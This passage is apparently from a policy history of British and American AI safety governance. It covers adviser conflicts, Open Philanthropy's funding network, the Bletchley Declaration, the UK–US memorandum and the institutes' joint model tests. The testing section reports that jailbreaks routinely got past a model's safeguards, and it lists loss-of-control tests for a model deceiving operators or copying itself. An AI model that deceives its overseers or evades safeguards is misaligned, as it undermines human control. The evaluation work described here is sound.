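| Yoshua Bengio, board member | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google in grants made between 2016 and 2022 | Google's money should have counted against him |

The documented links are specific and mostly easy to check. The Citizens, for example, cited Open Philanthropy's disclosure that Christiano was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, at the time of its grant to OpenAI.

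The inferences are weaker, and The Citizens phrased many of them as questions, such as how Christiano's links had "helped him". Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally" received the $2.3 million, which makes it sound like income. But Krueger led a research group at Cambridge, and grants of this kind usually pay for students and computers. DeepMind's founders invested in Clifford's company, so the investment did not give him a share of DeepMind's profits.

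The Citizens also left out most of the board, whose seven members included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a family doctor who led the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Security officials have their own reasons to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks, without prompting from effective altruists. Their presence does less to explain the government's interest in the risk of losing control of AI.

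The dates are a bigger problem for the critics. The government announced the board on 7 September, three months after Sunak announced the summit. Christiano, Bengio and Krueger may have shaped what the Taskforce tested, but they arrived too late to have caused the change of course, unless they were advising ministers informally in the spring. Clifford and Hogarth are better candidates for having caused it, since Clifford advised Sunak on setting up the Taskforce and Hogarth published his essay on "God-like AI" in April.

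### Declared interests and scarce experts

According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Hogarth had invested in four AI companies within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, and so gave up any profit from Anthropic's later growth. He arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He remained a partner in his investment fund, Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the Taskforce's scope.

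DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists dozens of start-ups but no direct holding in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It dates from his later role as an adviser on AI opportunities, so it does not prove what he owned in 2023. The public had less information at the time. The government had announced in June 2023 that Hogarth would sell some investments, but when The Citizens asked how it was managing the other advisers' conflicts of interest, DSIT did not reply.

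These arrangements address the suspicion that advisers wanted to make money. They cannot establish whether the advice was balanced, because selling shares does not change an adviser's opinions.

A second defence is that experts with no company ties were scarce. Neil Lawrence, a professor at Cambridge, warned peers in September 2023 of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", meaning that companies might shape the rules for their own benefit. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) gives his title as DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. Excluding everyone with a link to the industry would therefore have excluded him, despite his warning.

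But scarcity explains only part of the government's choice. Few people could test a frontier model, but plenty of British academics, lawyers and charities knew about discrimination and privacy. The government could have given them a bigger role, and it had just dismissed eight independent advisers. Clifford did tell MPs, in evidence published by the House of Commons, that he counted bias, misinformation and election interference as safety risks. The Taskforce also planned to test AI's effects on society.

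Some of the advice was British. Jess Whittlestone, who had worked at both of Cambridge's AI risk centres before joining the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, spent much of her time in 2023 advising British officials, according to TIME. Effective altruism also started partly in Oxford, so an adviser's links to the movement are poor evidence that their ideas were American.

The Citizens suggested that companies talked about distant catastrophes to distract from present harms and to keep out competitors. Many of these companies' founders had feared dangerous AI long before they had commercial interests to protect, so the concern was probably sincere. The suspicion that they wanted rules to shut out smaller rivals is also hard to apply to Britain, which imposed no such rules. If the companies' interests influenced British policy, they explain the voluntary approach better than they explain the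 talk of extinction, though ministers already had their own reasons to avoid a law.

### Open Philanthropy in Washington

Politico soon made a similar charge about the United States. Its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found that Open Philanthropy, which had also paid for AI research at Oxford, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

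Three senators were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay the fellows' salaries, but a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office thought the practice disguised where the money came from.

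Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks, giving $97 million over several years to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and more than $15 million in spring 2023 to RAND, whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology policy in the Biden White House. It also had close ties to Anthropic. One of its staff sat on the company's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic but promised to give any returns to charity.

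Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. His account differs slightly from an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also welcomed a range of views. Several of the offices replied that fellows worked under supervision and that politicians made the decisions. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Washington had too few staff who understood technology, a problem Whitehall also had.

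Some of the same people and groups were advising both governments. Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote in April 2023 that he had shown about 40 congressional staff a plan for licensing advanced AI. By September his team was a partner of the British Taskforce. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, was another partner and had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

It seems more likely that one network approached both governments at about the same time than that American officials adopted its framing first and passed it on to Britain. None of the four advisers in the table came to the Taskforce from the American government, although Alstott had worked in the Biden White House. The British government also put the network's concerns at the centre of its policy sooner than the American government did. In Washington the network still had powerful opponents, such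 as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

This is better evidence against a transfer from Washington than against one from Silicon Valley, because Open Philanthropy was based in San Francisco and its money was American. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, who had worked at the US institute, described a cluster of safety groups east of San Francisco Bay with formal or informal links to Open Philanthropy. Reich was also linked to it, as a former board member of the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.

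But the AI safety community was more international than its funding. Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain* describes effective altruist chapters around the world. An academic study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, finds that overlapping groups have merged into one community, with members in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Web forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions help hold it together. A researcher in Oxford and an official in Washington could pick up the same idea through this community without either government having endorsed it.

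### Attacks on the network, 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 an opinion piece in The Daily Beast objected to plans to give Christiano a job at the US institute, citing a report of a staff revolt at the institute's parent agency, NIST. The piece said he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 50%. The Commerce Department appointed him the institute's head of AI safety the following month.

Opponents could reasonably ask whether someone with such strong views would judge test results fairly. Some of the article's other evidence was weak. It suggested that a co-author of a government-funded report shared the movement's views, partly because he had spent years on an online forum popular with its members. The co-author denied being an effective altruist. Christiano's career fits poorly with the idea that Britain imported its policy from Washington, since he advised the British government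 before he worked for the American one.

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the White House, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of the technology. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a few donors and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. Sacks contrasted China, where 83% of poll respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, with the United States, where 39% did. That gap is poor evidence for his theory, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wanted the technology's benefits.

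Sacks and the critics of 2023 largely agreed about where the money came from but disagreed about its effect. The Citizens thought the talk of extinction protected the big AI companies, while Sacks, who favoured as little regulation as possible, thought it had turned the public against AI. His attack also shows that this network did not depend on the White House's approval, so British officials who kept listening to it in 2025 were not copying Trump's administration.

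Müller and Spielkamp raise a more philosophical objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should dominate decisions made now. Suppose a policy reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Counting 10^16 possible future people as well, it saves 10 billion, more than everyone now alive. In this calculation the policy outweighs almost any present injustice, even though the one in a million is a guess. Müller and Spielkamp argue that such calculations look neutral but push aside rights and democratic choices, and that this suits companies because it leaves their current business alone.

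The critics' objection to calculations that count future generations is fair, but British policy did not need those calculations. An official who gives no weight to future generations can still worry about a pandemic or an attack on hospitals, and a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today would mean 80 million deaths on average.

### Jobs at Anthropic

Suspicion of company influence grew when people who had shaped Sunak's policy went to work for Anthropic, starting with his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith. ACOBA was the committee that vetted jobs for former ministers and senior officials, and its *Advice Letter* (2025) says he attended the May 2023 meeting with the company heads as an observer and did not speak. He got the Anthropic job after answering an advertisement.

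Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company later in 2025. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) set conditions lasting two years from the day he left office in July 2024. During that time he could not:

- lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf;
- advise Anthropic on bids or contracts involving the government;
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on policies where his time as Prime Minister created a conflict.

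These conditions expired in July 2026, but a ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak was also subject to Parliament's rules against paid lobbying. He said he would give his pay to a charity he founded with his wife. *Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026) reports that he was among those blocked from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

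The committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward for Sunak's decisions in office, but accepted that some of his policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic". It based its conclusion on written information from Sunak, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic rather than an independent investigation.

Clifford's move caused the biggest row. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes him as saying that no "one actor" should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI. Anthropic told reporters that he would stay out of matters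 involving the company (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. The Guardian said senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that officials had known of the plan since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford could stay until 6 November, but ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime.

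openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that British start-ups would now have to compete with a lobbyist who knew every politician and official who mattered. That is a serious complaint about access in 2026, but it does not show that Anthropic chose British policy in 2023. A job taken three years later can have affected earlier decisions only if somebody expected or hoped for it at the time. In Sunak's case this is at least conceivable, because the Institute for Government noted in November 2023 that some people already thought he might end up in Silicon Valley. But Anthropic also had an obvious reason to hire people who already shared its concerns, and this would produce the same pattern without anybody having traded favours.

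### Evidence of influence

A record of what ministers intended before they heard the advice and what they did afterwards would help show that an adviser changed British policy, and did not merely have the chance to. An email proposing a sentence that later appeared in a minister's speech would be good evidence, especially if the sentence replaced a different one in earlier drafts. The evidence would be stronger still if the minister had first resisted the idea, or if officials who heard from other advisers had reached a different decision.

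The network could get its concerns onto the agenda more easily than it could get its preferred law passed. Politico confirmed that Alstott had circulated his licensing plan, and Matheny publicly recommended licensing too, but neither Congress nor the British government adopted it. The industry was also divided. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them.

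In the clearest known case of companies changing British plans in 2023, they refused to hand over model weights. Their power came from owning the models the government wanted to test, and advisers were not involved.

Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history of this policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also helped make the policy, as its links to *Frontier AI Regulation* and the British list of company practices show. According to Clifford's entry in the DSIT register, a relative of his was a research scholar at the Centre and had been seconded to the department. People at the Centre still write about the subject, and one of its summer fellows co-wrote a piece on British AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). The history by Ritchie and colleagues is therefore worth checking against the original documents, as with Boris Johnson's 2019 speech.

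## The two institutes and their memorandum, November 2023 to January 2025

By the end of October 2023 the British and American governments had both published what they wanted from the developers of frontier AI, but neither had a permanent body to test the models. Britain announced one the week before the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the United States announced its own on the summit's first day. Both were called the AI Safety Institute. Five months later the governments signed a memorandum on how they would cooperate, and before the end of 2024 the institutes had tested two American models ahead of their release.

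### Two announcements six days apart

Britain announced its institute first, when Sunak (2023) promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute" in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October. He argued that AI companies were the only ones testing their models, that competition gave them a reason to hurry, and that only governments could properly judge threats to national security. He wanted testing instead of early legislation, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

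President Biden's executive order, signed four days later, did not mention an institute. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced a United States AI Safety Institute in a speech at the American embassy in London. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, announced it at Bletchley the same day. The White House's fact sheet for the trip, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), describes Britain's institute as "planned", which it was until 2 November, when Sunak made the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent under its new name, with Ian Hogarth still as chair.

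Britain announced its institute six days before the United States, but its practical lead was longer because the Taskforce had already spent four months building a team. Raimondo was still recruiting. According to Reuters' *U.S. to launch its own AI Safety Institute*, she told academics and companies at the summit that she would probably ask them to join a consortium. In mid-November, NIST was still gathering outside experts at a workshop in Washington (NIST, 2023).

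The shared name is modest evidence that the Americans borrowed from the British. They could have called a new office in a standards agency something other than an "AI Safety Institute", and Biden's officials had not used the name in the executive order two days before the office was announced. But those officials may have chosen it in private, or agreed it with Sunak's staff. The two institutes had a partnership by 2 November, so officials from both countries had evidently been talking before either announcement.

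Reporters saw the two governments as competing. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described an American government unwilling to let its ally lead. Axios (2023) noted that leaders promised to act together while unveiling competing measures, and GZERO Media (2023) asked whether the Americans had upstaged Sunak. The Institute for Government mentioned the same debate but counted the institutes' promise to work together among the summit's achievements.

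Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, praised Sunak's "great leadership", and Raimondo promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institutes would work "in lockstep". Guests at a summit usually say such things, so the timing of the American announcement is more informative. The Biden administration announced its institute in England, in a week that Sunak had chosen. It might well have created one anyway, but the summit probably determined when.

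### Harris's speech in London

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with huge cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which she said people often called the "existential threats of AI". She then asked her audience to consider some other cases:

- a pensioner who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm;
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs;
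- a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

Vice President Harris proposed that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. She suggested that harm to individuals could be existential for them, and that a flood of disinformation could be existential for democracy. The Independent reported this as a call to look beyond existential fears (*Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'*).

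Harris was using the word "existential" differently from the researchers who had made it popular. A wrongful conviction can destroy a man's life without threatening humanity, and even biological weapons that "could endanger the lives of millions" would not meet Nick Bostrom's definition. She did not mention loss of control, although it was half the agenda of the summit she was about to attend.

Her argument does not depend on the word "safety", though. She was saying that a government which uses that word for catastrophe and a milder one for everything else has already decided whose problems come first. That objection is fair, but it is less useful for deciding what a testing institute should do. A scientist who finds that a model can help to design a pathogen learns nothing about how an insurer treats pensioners, and the insurer's customers need a regulator with powers over insurers.

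Sunak had also addressed these problems. In his speech the week before, he promised that the UK institute would study the whole range of risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". He quoted the statement about the risk of extinction and warned that humanity could lose control of AI "completely", but he also told people not to lose sleep over it. The two leaders' lists of dangers overlapped a good deal, but they disagreed more about law. Harris called the companies' voluntary promises an initial step and wanted Congress to legislate, arguing that without regulation some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and of democracy.

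She also had support from donors. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, had committed more than $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk, was not among them. American philanthropy was therefore funding both her view of the problem and the one that Sunak emphasised.

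### What each side got into the Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China, agreed on a joint declaration on the first day of the summit. Harris gave her speech that afternoon, too late to affect the wording, though American negotiators could have made the same points earlier. The table compares passages from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with earlier British and American documents.

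| In the declaration | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the best existing ones | The British definition of September 2023 |
| Risks from "intentional misuse" and from "unintended issues of control" | The British agenda for the summit: misuse and loss of control |
| A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation | The British white paper of March 2023 |
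| AI already in use in housing, employment, health and justice | The sections of Biden's order on tenants, workers, patients and sentencing |
| Fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and accountability | American documents since the Blueprint of 2022, but also the British white paper and European policy |
| Testing as a responsibility of the developers | The White House commitments and the British list of practices |

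The British contribution is easy to identify because Britain, as host, prepared the draft. The American contribution is harder to isolate, since Brazil, India and the European Union also cared about bias and human rights, and any of them could have asked for the lines on those subjects.

The text gives frontier risks priority over everyday harms. The countries called everyday harms such as discrimination "critically important", but promised to focus their future work on frontier risks. The text doesn't use "existential" or "extinction". Its strongest term is "catastrophic", applied to harm that could be deliberate or accidental. The British got their subject into a text that both China and the United States could accept, but without the word "existential", which their own officials had used in March and May.

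The declaration required no specific action from any government, since each could adapt its policy to national circumstances. Two other results of the summit were more practical. Eleven countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety testing, and Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international report on the science of AI risk. Sunak modelled the report on the UN panel that assesses climate change research.

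### Different jobs under the same name

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, quoted Good's remark that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". British ministers were now citing the man who had described the intelligence explosion in 1965. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. Officials expected the early tests to cover:

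- abilities that help criminals or terrorists, such as hacking or biology;
- effects on society, including biased answers, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- how well a model's safeguards hold up against attack;
- loss of control, for instance whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself.

The UK institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told peers that another reason for the state to run some of the tests was that a private company may get into legal trouble if it checks whether its model can help with a weapon.

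The American institute built on NIST's existing work. It was to write guidelines and benchmarks for finding dangerous abilities, and to run its own tests. It would also advise regulators on watermarking, privacy, transparency and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The US Department of Commerce (2023) added that the institute would give outside researchers places to test systems.

Both institutes could therefore study bias and biological weapons, but they were supposed to produce different things. The British institute resembled a laboratory that advises ministers, while the American one resembled a standards office with a laboratory attached. American officials may have copied the British name, but they gave it to a kind of institution they already understood.

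### The memorandum, clause by clause

Donelan and Raimondo signed the memorandum in Washington on 1 April 2024. Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, said it fulfilled a promise she had made at Bletchley. The next day the UK government published a summary of its "key elements", in which the partners set out these plans:

1. The institutes intend to build an "interoperable" programme of research. Two phone networks are interoperable if their customers can call each other. Similarly, each institute would keep its own programme but be able to use the other's results.
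2. They intend to develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods, computer infrastructure and procedures.
3. They intend to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This is the only clause with a number in it, and so the only one they could clearly fail to fulfil. It is also undemanding, since nobody needs a company's permission to test a model that is already public.
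4. They intend to collaborate on technical research, partly to encourage "sociotechnical policy alignment". "Sociotechnical" here means taking account of both the technology and the society that uses it.
5. They intend to "explore" exchanges of staff. They could do so by holding a meeting and deciding against it.
6. They intend to share information about all their activities, as far as laws and contracts allow.
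7. Both governments intend to work with other countries on international standards for testing, and to make similar agreements elsewhere.

The reference to contracts in the sixth clause gave the companies some control over what the institutes could share. Suppose a developer lets the UK institute test an unreleased model on condition that the results stay confidential. If the tests reveal a dangerous flaw, British scientists cannot tell their American colleagues unless the developer gives permission or the institute has already negotiated an exception. Depending on such agreements, which neither Parliament nor Congress had approved, a promise to share everything could cover very little in practice.

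In the memorandum, the partners "intend" to do most of these things, which is how governments state a plan without creating a legal duty. Donelan's account for MPs, published as UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), was firmer in places. She told them that the institutes "will work together to develop international standards".

In the summary, the phrase "with a view to increasing alignment over time" describes the purpose of looking for new ways to collaborate. It commits the governments to little, because they set no deadline or measure of alignment and did not specify who should move towards whom. If Britain tested models for bias and the United States did not, the Americans could increase alignment by starting or the British by stopping. Donelan left the phrase out of her statement to Parliament and reported instead that the institutes were aligning their "scientific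 approaches". That is a narrower aim, because two laboratories can use the same test and still advise their governments differently.

Some of the vocabulary had an American precedent. In her statement for the launch of the UK institute in November 2023, Raimondo looked forward to "information-sharing, research collaboration, interoperability, and policy alignment", and all four ideas appear in the memorandum. British officials had used "sociotechnical" repeatedly in the institute's founding paper, although NIST used the word too. The most likely explanation is that both sides contributed to the draft, with the Americans supplying more of the framework.

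Raimondo also stuck to Harris's theme. Computer Weekly's *US and UK agree AI safety collaboration* quotes her as saying that the partnership would speed up work "across the full spectrum of risks", to national security and to society. Donelan spoke of the "special relationship" and of tackling the technology's risks head on.

### Software, an office and access to models

The shared approach to testing needed shared tools. The most important was Inspect, a free software library for testing AI models that the UK institute released on 10 May 2024. A tester uses Inspect to give a model a set of tasks, let it use tools such as a command line, and score the results. Without a common system, two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and still get different scores, because one allows it more attempts or explains the task more clearly. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute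 releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Hogarth hoped that other countries' institutes would build on Inspect.

Ten days later the UK institute announced an office in San Francisco. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that it would help his staff to work "hand in glove with the US" and recruit from a wider pool. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* listed joint evaluations among the office's purposes. Landi (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*, emphasised closer ties with Silicon Valley. These reasons are compatible, but the location seems better suited to working with AI companies than with the American government. The office would be near OpenAI and Anthropic, but about 2,400 miles from NIST's headquarters near Washington.

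The institutes began using the information-sharing clause that summer. When Anthropic, an American company, released its first Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in June, it announced that the UK institute had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with the US institute under the memorandum.

The US institute got its own access on 29 August 2024, through agreements that would let it examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It planned to work with its British partners on suggesting safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but they were in writing, unlike Sunak's loose initial phrase about "early or priority access" in June 2023.

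### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their test results on 19 November. By then Britain had a Labour government, which had kept the arrangement. The test covered four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

The institutes' evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was joint only in a loose sense. They discussed methods and interpretation, then each tested the model with its own tasks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks.

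In many of those tasks, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software described a job and the available tools, and the model responded with a command. The software ran the command on a sealed-off computer and returned the result, and the model then chose its next step. This continued until the model finished the job or ran out of steps.

The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. Private challenges are useful because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. Claude did slightly worse on the private challenges, which might mean it had seen some of the public answers, but the sample was too small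 to tell.

Both institutes gave the model ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded, a measure called Pass@10. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The method makes sense for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it has not. On Cybench, Claude averaged 26.5% on single attempts and 32.5% with ten.

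In biology, the US institute asked Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Claude did much worse than human experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well as they did on tables. With software tools, it slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

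Most of the publicly known "jailbreaks" that American testers tried, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past the safeguards. British testers added attacks of their own and also got past the safeguards routinely. NIST noted in its account that what counts as a harmful request varies between places, including between Britain and the United States, so the two institutes could not assume they agreed on what a model should refuse, even while trying to align their methods.

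The UK institute also had people help the model when it got stuck. In a task called My Place, Claude consistently found two of the three weaknesses it needed, but even with hints it could not exploit the cryptographic one. Such tests are closer to real misuse, since a criminal would normally work alongside the model.

### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. The institutes published their test results on 18 December. They did not test safeguards this time, and the version they tested lacked some of the public version's protections. That version also had trouble using tools, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from mistakes.

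The US institute had more help than before. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The table gives the main scores from both exercises, each beside the best score among the comparison models.

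| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
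| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. In the scores for improving programs, 0% means no improvement and 100% means matching the best human result.

The two institutes' hacking results for o1 seem to conflict. It was the best model on the American test but did worse than Claude on the British one. Its lead on the American test came from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. A government that saw only one set of results would have had a different impression of o1 than one that saw both, which is a good argument for having two laboratories with different tests.

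The British scores were also uncertain. In November the upgraded Claude solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level tasks. In December the same model solved 46% of 13, according to the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), a difference of roughly one task. On the American test, no model in either exercise solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest.

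In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release. The institutes gave the companies their initial findings before each release. The public saw the findings four weeks after release for Claude and about two weeks after for o1, so nobody outside the companies could have used the tests to stop a launch.

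Neither exercise tested for discrimination, although it had been part of the US institute's original job and Harris had made it central to her idea of safety. The reports also had no section on deception or self-replication, which the British founding paper had listed under loss of control. The tests of AI development were relevant to loss of control, since an AI system that can improve other systems may be harder to control. But the institutes concentrated on misuse, the part of the problem that both governments had always accepted.

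### A public model and an international network

Claude and o1 were not yet public when the institutes tested them, so neither exercise strictly fulfilled the clause about a publicly accessible model. A less famous test of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, did fulfil it. American, British and Singaporean testers carried out that test between October and November 2024, using three standard sets of questions, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages.

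This exercise was almost useless as a test of danger because the best models already did very well on some of the questions. According to NIST, its purpose was to learn how to run a test jointly, and the technical staff met weekly to coordinate. It was the dullest of the three exercises but also the most collaborative, because all three institutes gave the same model the same questions.

The two institutes were preparing for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Raimondo had launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The countries at Bletchley had already promised to support a "network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Hogarth wrote in his May progress report that he wanted a network of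 institutes, which would save companies from dealing with each country separately.

The network had ten members, counting the European Union as one. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not a member. Britain had started the summits and had the most experienced institute, but the American government launched the network and hosted its first meeting. Bloomberg's prediction that Washington would not give up leadership had largely come true, though Britain seems to have cooperated willingly.

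### Money, staff and powers

The UK institute had much more money. The British government had started the Taskforce with £100 million, about $125 million at 2024 exchange rates. It promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute. The true ratio is uncertain because these sums cover different periods and the British one originally included other work. The UK institute also had priority use of new public supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge.

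By May 2024 the UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers, up from the one Hogarth had found in the department a year earlier. The US institute could make up for a small budget by borrowing people, as it did for the o1 test. The UK institute had security officials on its advisory board and could also draw on the intelligence services.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
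| First publicly announced promise of early access to models | June 2023, from three companies | August 2024, from two companies |
| Power to demand a model for testing | None | None |
| Legal duty on companies to report test results to the government | None | Yes, to the Department of Commerce, under Biden's order |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The American government had more legal power over OpenAI and Anthropic than the British government did. Both were American companies, and the Commerce Department had authority under Biden's order to require information about their largest models. If either company stopped cooperating with the UK institute, British ministers had no law to compel it. The UK institute was better funded but depended more on the companies' goodwill. This weakness would matter in 2026, when Britain had to argue for its access to American models.

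### Which institute learned from which?

In 2023 and 2024 the Americans learned more from the British than the other way round, at least about how to run a government testing laboratory. The UK Taskforce was working before the US institute existed, and Sunak was first to announce the name "AI Safety Institute". The UK institute had tested at least one unreleased model by early 2024 and was passing results to Washington by June.

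Inspect, which is British software, is the clearest evidence of borrowing. The US institute adapted Cybench to run on it for both joint tests, and did the same with the challenges in improving machine-learning programs. Rewriting working code to fit another country's software is a stronger sign of borrowing than using a similar phrase in a press release. However, it shows that the US institute borrowed technique, not that it adopted the British view of which dangers matter most.

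The Americans contributed Raimondo's vocabulary to the memorandum, and her department organised the network. The US institute's written agreements with two of the leading companies probably made the joint tests easier to arrange. NIST also had more than a century of experience in measurement and standards, which a year-old British start-up inside a ministry could hardly match.

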